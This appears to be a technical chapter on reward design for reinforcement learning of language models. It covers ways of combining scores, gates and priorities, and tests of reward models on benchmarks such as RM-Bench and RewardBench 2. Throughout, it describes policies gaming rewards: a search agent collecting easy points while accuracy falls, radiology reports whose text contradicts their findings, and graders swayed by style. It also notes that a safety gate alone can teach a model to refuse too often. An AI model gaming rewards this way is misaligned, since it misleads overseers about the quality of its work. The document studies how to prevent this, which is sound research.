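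Models sometimes reason better in languages other than English. When Wu and colleagues told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct which language to answer in, it solved more school maths problems on average in Chinese than in English. Training on responses in several languages raised its accuracy on the multilingual version of the test to 75.9%, compared with 73.0% after training on English responses alone.

Even so, the policy gradually switched to English without being rewarded for it. By the third pass through the training data, 99.7% of its responses to Thai questions were in English when the prompt left the choice of language open. A developer who wants Thai users to be able to read the reasoning would need to reward the use of Thai, which might reduce accuracy somewhat.

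### The structure of a radiology report

Myronenko, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *NV-Reason-CT*, trained a model to write reports on CT scans, the three-dimensional X-ray images that radiologists use to examine organs. The model writes a report on the chest or abdomen, followed by an answer block, a tagged list of the abnormalities it found. Its reward is:

reward = 2 × findings score + 0.5 × structure score + length penalty

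The findings score measures how closely the list in the answer block matches a reference list. It is twice the number of findings that appear in both lists, divided by the lists' combined length. The structure score is based on the report's layout.

| What the program checks | Share of the structure score |
|---|---|
| The standard parts of a report are present and in order | 0.15 |
| The headings for each organ are present and in order | 0.55 |
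| The sections and the concluding "impression" contain text | 0.20 |
| The impression is a numbered or bulleted list | 0.10 |

The length penalty is 0 for responses of 180 to 900 tokens and grows outside that range to a maximum of −1. A response of 90 or 1,050 tokens loses 0.5. Without this penalty, the policy could write only the list of findings and lose at most 0.5 for structure.

Myronenko and colleagues state that the structure score "does not itself assess the clinical correctness of the prose". The findings score doesn't either, because it uses only the answer block. Here are the rewards for five hypothetical reports on a scan with three abnormalities. All five reports have an acceptable length and perfect structure.

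| Report | Findings score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Lists all three abnormalities | 1 | 2.5 |
| Lists two of the three | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| Lists three abnormalities that aren't there | 0 | 0.5 |
| Lists all three, but writes the answer block twice | 0 | 0.5 |
| Lists all three, but the report itself calls the scan normal | 1 | 2.5 |

The fourth report is correct but scores no higher than the third, which is entirely wrong, because the parser, which extracts the answer, sets the findings score to 0 unless there is exactly one answer block. If the parser accepted any matching block, the policy could write several lists and get credit for the best. The policy can also learn to write a single block, but until it does, a formatting mistake gets the same findings score as a complete failure to read the scan.

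The last report is more worrying, because a doctor would read the text and the reward gives the model no reason to correct it. The text of the trained model's reports seems to be about as accurate as its direct answers. On a public set of chest scans, findings taken from its reports had an average F1 score of 0.592, compared with 0.614 when it answered yes-or-no questions about each abnormality. Before reinforcement learning, the model had also learned from reports in which the text and the list agreed.

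The weights can also make layout count for more than content. On a scan with ten abnormalities, missing one lowers the reward by 0.11, while leaving out all the organ headings lowers it by at least 0.275.

Myronenko and colleagues limit the effect of small differences in layout. They subtract the average reward for the 16 responses to a scan, as usual, but divide by the spread of rewards across the whole training batch. Suppose one of 16 otherwise equal reports loses 0.05 in reward because its impression has no bullets or numbers. Dividing by the group's own spread would give that report an advantage of −3.87, while dividing by a batch spread of 0.5 would give it only −0.09.

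### A reward made only of surface features

NV-Reason-CT's reward at least includes a check on the findings. Mishra, Awasthi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models*, left out any such check. They wanted a small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, to give fuller and better-organised answers to medical questions, and added up four terms:

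- length: the number of words divided by 50, up to a maximum of 1
- variety: the number of different words divided by the total number of words
- punctuation: 0.3 if the response has any sentence-ending punctuation
- a penalty of 0.3 for responses of fewer than five words

One of their test questions comes from someone who has chest pain after exercise and asks whether it is serious. The answer "Stop exercising and call emergency services right now." has eight words, all different, so it scores 0.16 + 1 + 0.3 = 1.46. A 50-word answer that tells the person to ignore the pain scores 1 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.2 if 45 of its words are different. (The paper puts the maximum reward at about 1.3, but the terms as written can add up to 2.3.)

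After training on 2,000 medical prompts, the average response grew from 34.2 to 62.8 tokens and from 2.1 to 4.6 sentences, and its words became more varied. These measurements show that the policy learned to write responses that earn a higher reward, but not that its explanations improved. To judge the explanations, Mishra and colleagues compared answers to just five questions themselves. They found the new answers better organised and saw no obvious loss of accuracy, which they attribute to medical knowledge the model already had. They acknowledge that the reward does not measure medical correctness or safety, so a long, varied and wrong answer could score highly.

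## Combining several scores into one reward

Reinforcement learning needs a single number for each response, so a developer who scores correctness, format, length and safety separately has to merge the scores. The simplest way is a weighted sum:

reward = correctness + 0.5 × format

Suppose the policy writes four wrong answers to a hard problem, and two of them follow the required layout. The rewards are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.25, so the two answers with the right layout get an advantage of +1 and the other two get −1. Every token in a response has the same advantage, so the policy becomes more likely to repeat the wrong reasoning in those two answers as well as their layout. A smaller weight on layout wouldn't help, because dividing by the standard deviation would bring the advantages back to +1 and −1.

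If the developer multiplies correctness by format, all four answers get 0 and the policy learns nothing from them. But a right answer in the wrong layout also gets 0. A third formula, correctness × (1 + 0.5 × format), gives that answer a positive reward.

| Response | Sum | Product | Format bonus for right answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, required layout | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Right, other layout | 1 | 0 | 1 |
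| Wrong, required layout | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, other layout | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third formula is an example of gating, in which one score counts only if another reaches a required level. Early in training, the sum still has one advantage over the other two formulas because it lets the policy learn the layout from problems it always gets wrong, as DeepSeek's R1-Zero could.

### Keeping right answers above wrong ones

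A developer who sums the scores can at least make sure that no wrong answer scores higher than a right one, by making the reward for correctness larger than the biggest difference all the other scores combined can make.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A-RSI*, trained models to answer questions about images with a reward that meets this condition:

reward = correctness + 0.1 × format + 0.3 × stopping

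The stopping score is 0 if the response ends normally with a boxed answer, and −1 otherwise. A correct answer therefore gets at least 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and a wrong one at most 0.1, a gap of at least 0.6.

Microsoft AI's reward for problems with checkable answers also meets the condition:

reward = task score + 0.5 × language score − length penalty

The language score can add at most 0.5 to the task score, and the length penalty can subtract at most 0.2. If the task score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a right answer gets a total reward of at least 0.8 and a wrong one gets at most 0.5.

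Liu and colleagues tested their reward by writing seven responses to each of 1,000 training tasks and scoring them with the code used in training. The right answer scored higher than the wrong one on every task. But using the required format raised a wrong answer's reward by 0.1, and ending normally raised it by 0.3. These gains matter whenever the responses in a group tie on correctness. During one stretch of training, 196 prompts had responses with different rewards, and for 30 of them the differences came only from format or whether the response ended normally.

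The guarantee also depends on an accurate correctness score. On 110 multiple-choice tasks, the checker accepted responses that named the right option and then added unrelated text. A stricter checker changed only one score among 3,760 real multiple-choice responses, so the trained model had hardly exploited this flaw.

The stopping score may have contributed much of the improvement in Qwen3-VL-8B. The model's average accuracy on eleven benchmarks rose by 4.4 points. Questions where it finished its response both before and after training lowered the average by 0.75 points, so the whole gain came from questions where at least one response did not finish. The other model, MiMo-VL-7B, gained less, and most of its gain came from questions where both responses finished. The paper has no results from training without the stopping score, so the score's effect is uncertain.

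### Scores with different scales

A score's influence depends on how much it varies within a group as well as on its weight. Suppose a developer adds a correctness score of 0 or 1 to the output of a Bradley-Terry preference model, with equal weights. A right answer with a preference score of −5 totals −4, and a wrong answer with a preference score of −2 totals −2, so the wrong answer gets the higher reward. Microsoft AI adds that a score's spread can differ between prompts, so a weight that suits one prompt may not suit another.

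Adding the scores also hides differences between responses with the same total. In *GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose normalising each score separately by subtracting the group average and dividing by the group's standard deviation. They then add the normalised scores, with weights if needed, and rescale the sums across the whole training batch. The table compares the two methods on a made-up group, with equal weights and without the final rescaling.

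| Response | Correct | Well formatted | Sum | Advantage from the sum | Advantage with separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.73 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.58 |

The ordinary sum gives A, B and C the same score, although C is wrong. Normalising each score separately ranks C highest, because good formatting is rarer than correctness in this group and so gets a larger advantage. Doubling the weight of correctness would put A and B ahead of C with either method.

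Separate normalisation doesn't always distinguish responses with equal totals. In one of the paper's examples, two responses satisfy only the first requirement and a third satisfies only the second. Liu and colleagues write that their method gives non-zero advantages here, but with equal weights the advantages for the two requirements cancel exactly.

The method better reflects the size of an improvement. If one of two responses beats the other on both scores, it gets twice the advantage it would get for winning on one and tying on the other. With the ordinary sum, the advantage is the same in both cases.

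In the paper's first experiment, a small Qwen model learned to call outside tools, with one score for correct calls and one for format. Over five runs, normalising the scores separately instead of using the ordinary sum raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. A third version subtracted the group average from the sum without dividing by the spread. It reached 29.3% accuracy but never produced the correct format.

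In the second experiment, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved maths problems and earned a separate point for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows results on AIME, a difficult maths competition.

| Reward | Accuracy | Responses over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Ordinary sum | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Separate normalisation | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary sum, length point for right answers only | 53.3% | 29.2% |
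| Separate normalisation, length point for right answers only | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The policy learned brevity first because it is easier than correctness, and accuracy fell. Reducing the weight of the length point from 1 to 0.5 barely changed how many responses were too long, and the effect was clear only at 0.25. Giving the point only to correct answers worked better, and with separate normalisation the model ended up more accurate than it started. Separate normalisation helped less on the other maths tests. When wrong answers could also earn the length point, the ordinary sum was slightly more accurate on two of the five.

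In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, Jang, Campos and Qi (2026) tested NVIDIA's method at Cohere on a model with about 30 billion parameters. They scored correctness, reasoning quality and brevity. With equal weights, the average response shrank from 16,300 tokens to 6,200, and accuracy on three maths competitions fell from 71.1% to 55.9%. When correctness had 25 times the weight of each other score, accuracy was 70.0%, still slightly below the starting model's. Wrong answers could earn the brevity score in both runs, so neither run tested the combination that worked best for NVIDIA.

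Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports four failed attempts to normalise scores separately for an agent that answers questions by searching. Verma also calls this method GDPO but says it differs from NVIDIA's. One run was unstable or crashed, another ran out of memory, and none beat an earlier system that used a single combined score. Verma thinks the idea failed because the scores rose and fell together, and because giving them all the same spread weakened correctness. Because the runs had so many technical problems, they are weak evidence against the idea and provide little evidence about NVIDIA's version, which *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses to train a search agent.

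### Making one score depend on another

Verma's agent first learned from a weighted sum of scores. The main score, from 0 to 1, measured how closely the agent's answer matched the known answer. The agent also earned points for basing its answer on the text it had found, and lost points for making many searches, repeating searches or writing malformed requests.

Between steps 500 and 1,000, the share of test questions it answered exactly right fell from about 26.8% to 19.9%, while the training reward rose to about 0.50. The agent was collecting the easier points without getting more answers right. Verma argues that different weights would only have changed which easy points it collected, and replaced the sum with a gate:

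reward = match + gate × (sum of the other scores)

gate = match / (1 + e^−match)

The gate is 0 for an answer with no match, 0.31 for a match score of 0.5, and 0.73 for a perfect match. Because the gate increases gradually, an almost-right answer still receives some reward for good search habits.

Verma reports that this stopped the reward hacking. How much it improved accuracy is less clear. Two evaluations of the best later version, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave average accuracies of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma hasn't resolved the difference. That version also included a change to keep the policy's output varied.

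The gate also turns off penalties. An agent that makes 20 pointless searches and answers wrongly gets a reward of 0, the same as one that searches once and answers wrongly. For agents that use websites, Verma recommends applying safety checks, validity checks and repetition penalties to every attempt, and gating only extras such as efficiency. This also gives the policy something to learn from when every attempt fails.

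Microsoft AI uses a gate for safety. A language model judges whether each response complies with the safety policy. A response that doesn't comply gets the minimum reward. Responses that comply get a weighted mixture of the preference reward model's score and the other judges' scores.

A sum would be risky here, since most of the policy-breaking responses in Microsoft AI's audit still had high preference scores. Suppose the reward were the preference score plus 1 for compliance. A well-written answer to a dangerous request could get 4 + 0 = 4, while an awkward refusal could get only 2 + 1 = 3. With the gate, the refusal gets the higher reward whatever the preference scores are.

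A safety gate by itself could teach the model to refuse too often, since a refusal rarely breaks a safety policy. Microsoft AI therefore separately scores whether the response helps as much as it should, which lowers the reward for refusing a legitimate request. A gate also makes the judge's mistakes more serious, because a good response that is wrongly flagged scores no better than a dangerous one.

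### Strict priority

Microsoft AI has another method for tasks such as following instructions, where meeting the user's constraints matters more than writing well. The less important score counts only if every response in the group ties on the more important one. Here are three made-up groups of responses to a request for "fewer than 10 words".

| Which responses meet the limit | What determines the advantages |
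|---|---|
| Three of four | The word limit only |
| All four | The preference score only |
| None | The preference score only |

The two scores are never added, so their scales don't matter. However, the policy doesn't learn which of the three acceptable responses in the first group is best. In the last group, it learns to prefer the best-written of the failed responses, just as it did with the tidy wrong answers at the start. Strict priority protects the main score only when the responses differ on it, whereas a gate also protects it when they all fail.

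Ties also become rare when the main score is finely graded. Microsoft AI averages several verdicts from its judge on each criterion, so two responses of equal quality can easily get slightly different scores. Even a small, random difference would then switch off the preference score for the whole group.

Jang and colleagues apply priorities to individual responses instead of groups. They train one specialist model for correctness and reasoning and another for brevity, then train a new model to imitate both. If the new model's response is wrong or badly reasoned, the model learns from the correctness specialist's token probabilities for that response. If the response is sound but longer than average for its group, the model learns from the brevity specialist. A response that passes every check changes the new model very little. A further step removes any part of the brevity specialist's training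 signal that conflicts with the correctness specialist's.

The resulting model was 74.5% accurate, about the same as the first specialist, and achieved 47% of the brevity specialist's improvement in brevity. A policy trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the other scores gated on correctness, reached about 73% accuracy. With the specialist chosen at random for each response, the model kept only 30% of the first specialist's gain in accuracy.

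Qualities given lower priority can get worse. With four specialists, the model kept 91% of the available accuracy gain but became slightly worse than the starting model at checking its work and reasoning efficiently. Apart from the two-specialist version, which was trained three times, these results come from single runs.

### Learning the weights

Developers can also learn the weights from people's choices. ArmoRM, the 2024 reward model with 19 attributes, uses a small network to assign each attribute a weight based on the prompt. Training on preference pairs adjusts these weights and leaves the attribute scores unchanged. Correctness can count for more in a maths question than in a request for a poem. Developers can inspect the weights, but the weights reflect whatever trade-offs the annotators made, including any the annotators would not have defended if asked.

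ENCORE (AAAI 2026), a method for combining safety scores, sets the weights without further training. It gives less weight to rules whose ratings are spread almost evenly over the scale (high entropy), because these rules tend to be worse at identifying the response people prefer. Normalising each score separately makes no such distinction, so it would give HelpSteer2's unreliable coherence ratings the same spread as its much more reliable correctness ratings and amplify the noise in the coherence ratings.

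### When a right answer counts against itself

Gating length on correctness prevents short wrong answers from earning a bonus, but it can still discourage right answers. Vollmer (2026), in *Think Twice*, describes how this happened in Metis-1.6, a pair of language models built by a single researcher. The larger one, with 10 billion parameters, had this reward when training on maths and science problems:

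- right, and no longer than the median right answer in the group: 1
- right, but longer: 0.5
- wrong: 0

A long right answer always scores above a wrong one. But the policy learns from the difference between each reward and the group average, which rises as more answers are right. The table shows this difference for groups of 16 in which half of the right answers are long.

| Right answers | Group average | Short right answer | Long right answer | Wrong answer |
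|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.19 | +0.81 | +0.31 | −0.19 |
| 8 | 0.38 | +0.63 | +0.13 | −0.38 |
| 12 | 0.56 | +0.44 | −0.06 | −0.56 |
| 16 | 0.75 | +0.25 | −0.25 | – |

Once more than two thirds of the answers are right, the average reward exceeds 0.5 and every long right answer has a negative advantage. Training then makes these answers less likely, even when their reasoning is sound.

Accuracy on the science test GPQA Diamond rose from 35.9% to 43.9% in the first 40 steps of training, then fell to 34.3% by step 78. By then, the median response had shrunk from 1,122 tokens to 676. The average share of right answers had passed 56.7%, and it was above two thirds in some groups.

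Vollmer replaces any negative advantage for a right answer with 0. Training still favours short right answers and discourages wrong ones, but it no longer directly discourages long right ones. Long right answers can still become less common, because raising the probability of short ones lowers the probability of other answers. Vollmer used this rule for later training on coding, factual knowledge and agent tasks. It did not repeat the maths and science run with the rule, so it isn't certain that the negative advantages caused the decline.

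At the pass rates Microsoft AI trains on, its length penalty alone never gives a right answer a negative advantage. When 80% of the answers are right, the longest possible right answer loses 0.2 and gets a reward of 0.8, and the group average can't exceed 0.8. At a pass rate of 90%, the same answer would get 0.775 and could fall below the average.

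## Checking that a score measures the quality it is named after

A "correctness" score from a grader trained on correctness labels may not measure correctness. If the correct responses in the training data also tend to be long, confident and well organised, the grader can predict the labels fairly well from those features alone.

A developer can check for this in three ways:

- Correlation: score many responses for several qualities. If two scores nearly always rise and fall together, they may be measuring the same thing.
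- Controlled edits: change one quality of a response and leave the rest alone. A correctness score should fall when a fact becomes false and stay the same when only the layout changes.
- Training: train a policy on the score, then measure the named quality in some other way, such as with tests or human judges.

### Nineteen names, about five groups

ArmoRM, the reward model with 19 named scores, is a good subject for the correlation test. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, took a model already trained on preferences, froze it, and fitted 19 different weighted sums of its internal state to ratings from eight datasets. Most of the resulting scores were highly correlated with the verbosity score, so they subtracted a multiple of it from each one:

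adjusted score = score − λ × verbosity score

They chose each λ so that the adjusted score had no correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. If the longer answers in that dataset also covered more of the question, the adjustment removes some of the credit they deserved for doing so.

A 2026 audit of ArmoRM compared its unadjusted scores on 1,600 responses. Helpfulness and correctness had a correlation of 0.943, and the 19 scores fell into about five groups. The audit gets some of the scores' names wrong, listing "engagement", "relevance" and "depth", which are not among the model's outputs. These errors don't affect the number of groups, and the names of HelpSteer's five attributes, including helpfulness and correctness, match the model's outputs.

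The correlation of 0.943 between ArmoRM's correctness and helpfulness scores may be high because correct answers usually are more helpful. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between the two attributes in the HelpSteer ratings that ArmoRM learned from. The model's higher correlation doesn't by itself show a failure, because human ratings include errors that affect one attribute and not the other, and a model that predicts typical ratings leaves most of those errors out.

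To distinguish between the two explanations, a developer needs pairs of responses that differ in one quality but are similar in the others. The audit searched HelpSteer2 for pairs whose ratings differed by at least 2 points on one attribute and by at most 1 on the other four. It then measured how often the score named after that attribute ranked the two responses correctly.

| Attribute that differs | Pairs ranked correctly |
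|---|---|
| Verbosity | 95.0% |
| Complexity | 85.7% |
| Coherence | 67.1% |
| Helpfulness | 67.0% |
| Correctness | 64.5% |

Guessing would score 50%. The verbosity score clearly measures verbosity, while the correctness score only weakly measures correctness when helpfulness is nearly equal. Even a perfect grader wouldn't reach 100%, because people's ratings of correctness and helpfulness rarely differ this much, so an unusually large share of these pairs probably contain rating mistakes. The complexity figure comes from only 35 pairs.

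The verbosity score also shows why agreement with overall preferences is a poor test of whether a score measures the quality it is named after. On 800 pairs from an Anthropic dataset, where annotators had chosen the more helpful or the less harmful response, the score rated the preferred response higher only 39.0% of the time. This low agreement was not a fault in the score, since annotators weren't choosing responses for being wordy.

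### Plain right answers and polished wrong ones

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built from controlled edits. One example is a one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment about a cat that is both alive and dead until someone looks. A reward model gave the correct sentence a score of 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence false but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a closing phrase about "the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics" to the false sentence raised its score to 4.66, higher than that of the correct sentence.

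RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts covering chat, maths, coding and safety, each with a right and a wrong response. GPT-4o wrote nearly all of the responses, so a grader can't succeed by recognising a stronger model's writing. Each response comes in three styles: short, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting. Comparing every right version with every wrong version gives nine pairs per prompt. In the easy pairs the right response has the more elaborate style, in the normal pairs the styles match, and in the hard pairs the wrong response has the more elaborate style.

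The first two rows below come from the original paper. Weng and colleagues reported the rest in 2026, and the last row uses their combination of rubric, overall score and constraint checks.

| Grader | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 85.7% | 77.0% | 69.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
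| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, prompted | 89.6% | 87.9% | 85.1% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, combined reward | 94.6% | 91.7% | 87.1% |

In 2024 the Skywork model had the highest average of nearly 40 graders, yet it did worse than guessing on the hard pairs. On hard maths pairs it was right only 28.4% of the time, so style affected its scores more than correctness did. Its accuracy was 42.4 points lower on hard pairs than on easy ones, compared with gaps of 10.5 points for its successor and 4.5 for the prompted Qwen model. Length and formatting can still mislead newer graders, but much less easily.

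The edits may change content as well as style. GPT-4o made the short versions by summarising the detailed ones, cutting chat responses from about 350 tokens to 40. A short right answer may therefore lack useful content, and a summary of a wrong answer may leave out the mistake. Some preference for the longer response is reasonable in such cases. The benchmark also doesn't vary confidence or tone.

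Liu and colleagues also tested whether scoring the qualities separately solves the problem. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward scores correctness and verbosity separately, but its correctness scores clearly separated right from wrong responses only in the safety tasks. In maths and coding, the two sets of scores largely overlapped. The training data may explain part of this. The HelpSteer2 annotators had no coding expertise and NVIDIA had filtered out prompts containing code, so the correctness labels hardly covered programs, although the model still gives programs a correctness score.

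### RewardBench 2 by category

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lowers the score a grader can get by guessing. In most categories, the grader must score the one right response above three wrong ones, so guessing gets 25%. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts come from real conversations that earlier benchmarks had not used.

The table compares the grader with the highest average in the original paper with two from Weng and colleagues' 2026 results.

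| Category | What the grader has to recognise | Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | Skywork-Reward-V2-8B | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | The response without factual errors | 65.7 | 84.6 | 79.5 |
| Precise instructions | The response that obeys a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | 55.3 | 66.2 | 71.0 |
| Maths | The correct solution | 81.1 | 77.6 | 88.1 |
| Safety | The response that rightly refuses or complies | 90.9 | 96.7 | 92.2 |
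| Focus | The response that stays on the question | 86.7 | 98.4 | 82.7 |
| Ties | That several answers are equally right | 83.4 | 81.2 | 97.3 |
| Average | | 77.2 | 84.1 | 85.1 |

When a score is named after one quality, a grader's result in that category matters more than its average. In the original results, GPT-4.1 averaged 72.3, below Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its factuality score of 82.9 was much higher than Gemini's. A developer choosing between them by average would have picked the worse factuality grader. All three graders in the table score lowest on precise instructions, which is also the category where an ordinary program can check the answer exactly.

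The ties category tests whether a grader has unjustified preferences among equally correct answers. For example, "red" and "green" are equally correct when the prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow. Suppose a grader gives "red" 5, "green" 3 and the wrong answer "brown" 2. It scores both correct answers above the wrong one, but it loses marks because the gap between "red" and "green" is larger than the gap between "green" and "brown". In reinforcement learning, those scores would train the policy to always answer "red".

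### Following a stated style preference

A developer can state a style preference in the grader's prompt. Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether graders then apply it in *EVALUESTEER*. They wrote profiles of imaginary users with preferences about verbosity, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth, together with about 200 statements of the user's moral and cultural values. The grader chose which of two responses would better suit the user.

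The best of six graders chose correctly about 75% of the time when given the full profile. With only the relevant preferences, accuracy was above 99%, but this was nearly guaranteed because Ghate and colleagues had kept only conversations where GPT-4.1 answered perfectly under those conditions. The 75% still shows that graders often failed to apply the relevant preferences when the prompt also included irrelevant ones. A developer who grades one aspect of style should therefore give the grader only the rules for that aspect.

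Even without a user profile, five of the six graders preferred wordier responses, while Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred concise ones. When one response matched the user's style and the other matched the user's values, and the prompt didn't specify which mattered more, the graders chose the style match more often, by 33 percentage points on average. They still did so when the profile had only four statements about style and four about values, so the number of value statements wasn't the cause.

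### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Accuracy can't distinguish a grader that checks the named quality from one that relies on a clue that happens to point the same way. When a grader writes out its reasons, a developer can compare them with people's. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, used a dataset in which experts had explained their choices between two responses. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate reasons, and a language model matched these one to one with the grader's reasons:

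rationale consistency = human reasons the grader also gave / all human reasons

In one example, a user asks for ads of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips. Response A leaves out the name and exceeds the limit. The experts preferred response B, and so did the OpenAI models o3 and o3-mini. o3 checked the length and noticed the missing name, matching three of the experts' four reasons. o3-mini gave none of those reasons. It credited B for its emoji and for a heading with the words "Under 100 Characters", without checking the ads' length. A policy trained on such judgments could earn reward by adding the heading to ads of any length.

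The best of 19 models matched only about 40% of the human reasons. A model's unmatched reasons may still be right, since a grader can notice a real fault that the expert didn't write down. A written reason also may not be what determined the verdict.

The training results are stronger evidence. Wang and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B as graders. They rewarded one only for reaching the right verdict. For the other, they multiplied that reward by a score for how well its reasons matched the experts'.

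| Measure | Before training | Verdict only | Verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reasons matched | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| Human reasons matched, creative writing | 23.9% | 16.8% | 25.3% |
| RM-Bench accuracy | – | 84.9% | 87.1% |
| JudgeBench accuracy | – | 75.7% | 82.0% |

Rewarding a grader only for its verdicts made its reasons worse. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. The verdict reward didn't reveal this difference, because it was almost the same during training for this grader and the one trained on reasons. When Wang and colleagues used each grader to train a policy, the grader trained on reasons led to a higher creative writing score, 69.1% against 62.0%. Its 2-point lead on difficult general prompts was within the margin of error.

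### Comparing responses to different prompts

All the tests above compare responses to the same prompt. A developer who discards every response below a cutoff, or keeps the best 30% of a dataset, compares responses to different prompts, and Bradley-Terry training does nothing to make scores comparable across prompts.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in six reward models' scores on HelpSteer2, but roughly none of the variation in people's helpfulness ratings. For some of the models, scores therefore depended more on the prompt than on the response.

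Subtracting each prompt's average score can help, and the made-up example below shows when. A developer has two responses to prompt A and two to prompt B, and wants to keep the best two of the four.

| Response | Score | Score minus prompt average | Human rating, case 1 | Human rating, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 8 | +1 | 4 | 4 |
| A2 | 6 | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| B1 | 3 | +1 | 4 | 2 |
| B2 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |

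The original scores select A1 and A2, while the adjusted scores select A1 and B1. In case 1, the two prompts have equally good responses, so the adjustment is right. In case 2, the responses to A really are better, and the adjustment discards a 3 and keeps a 2.

Real data can resemble case 2. In the first HelpSteer dataset, 26% of the variation in human ratings is between prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski kept the top 30% of its responses by the original scores from each of six reward models. The kept responses had an average helpfulness rating of 3.20 to 3.33 out of 4, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. Subtracting each prompt's average score, estimated from separate responses, lowered the average rating by 0.07 to 0.33 points for all six models. The differences in score between prompts were too large, but they still contained useful information.

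A grader's accuracy within prompts doesn't show whether its scores are comparable across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained one small grader to match each prompt's average rating and another without that target. The second ranked slightly more pairs correctly, 76.1% against 75.3%, but the responses it selected had an average rating 0.12 points lower. Group-relative advantages avoid this problem because they compare responses only within a prompt.

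### How well benchmarks predict training results

Benchmark scores predict how well a reward model chooses among responses much better than they predict the results of training with it. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 responses to prompts from seven other benchmarks, and the quality of the choices had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' RewardBench 2 scores. When they used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning, very weak ones produced worse policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 led to about the same result. The cheap-verifier study found a similar pattern with rubrics.

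Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, chose the measures for their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, by checking them against training results. One part of the benchmark is based on human preferences and another on answers that a program can check. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* describes the training experiment. For each of nine reward models, the team trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on responses that the reward model had scored as better and worse. People then cast 12,190 votes in blind comparisons of the trained models.

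Accuracy on human preferences predicted the votes best, especially accuracy in a reward model's worst category, which had a correlation of 0.80 with the votes. LMArena suggests that a policy can exploit any area where the reward model is weak. But the team compared many measures on only nine reward models, so the highest correlation is probably too high. NVIDIA's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which had topped the original RewardBench with 92.0%, produced the policy with the lowest score of the nine, slightly below the untrained model's.

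People's votes measure overall preference, not correctness. On difficult prompts, a baseline that scored only verbosity agreed with people's choices 59.8% of the time, slightly more often than the Nemotron model did. On the questions with checkable answers, the same baseline was right 46% of the time. A developer can compare any named score with a length-only baseline in this way. If the baseline does almost as well as the grader, the test is not evidence that the grader measures anything besides length.

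RM-Bench has a weaker link to training results. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.55 between its results and the performance of trained policies, but the figure is based on only four reward models and could be due to chance.

The best reward model also depends on the policy. Malik and colleagues found that some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores barely improved the policy because they were built from a different version of Llama. They therefore recommend applying a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to a model from the policy's own family, instead of using the finished reward model.
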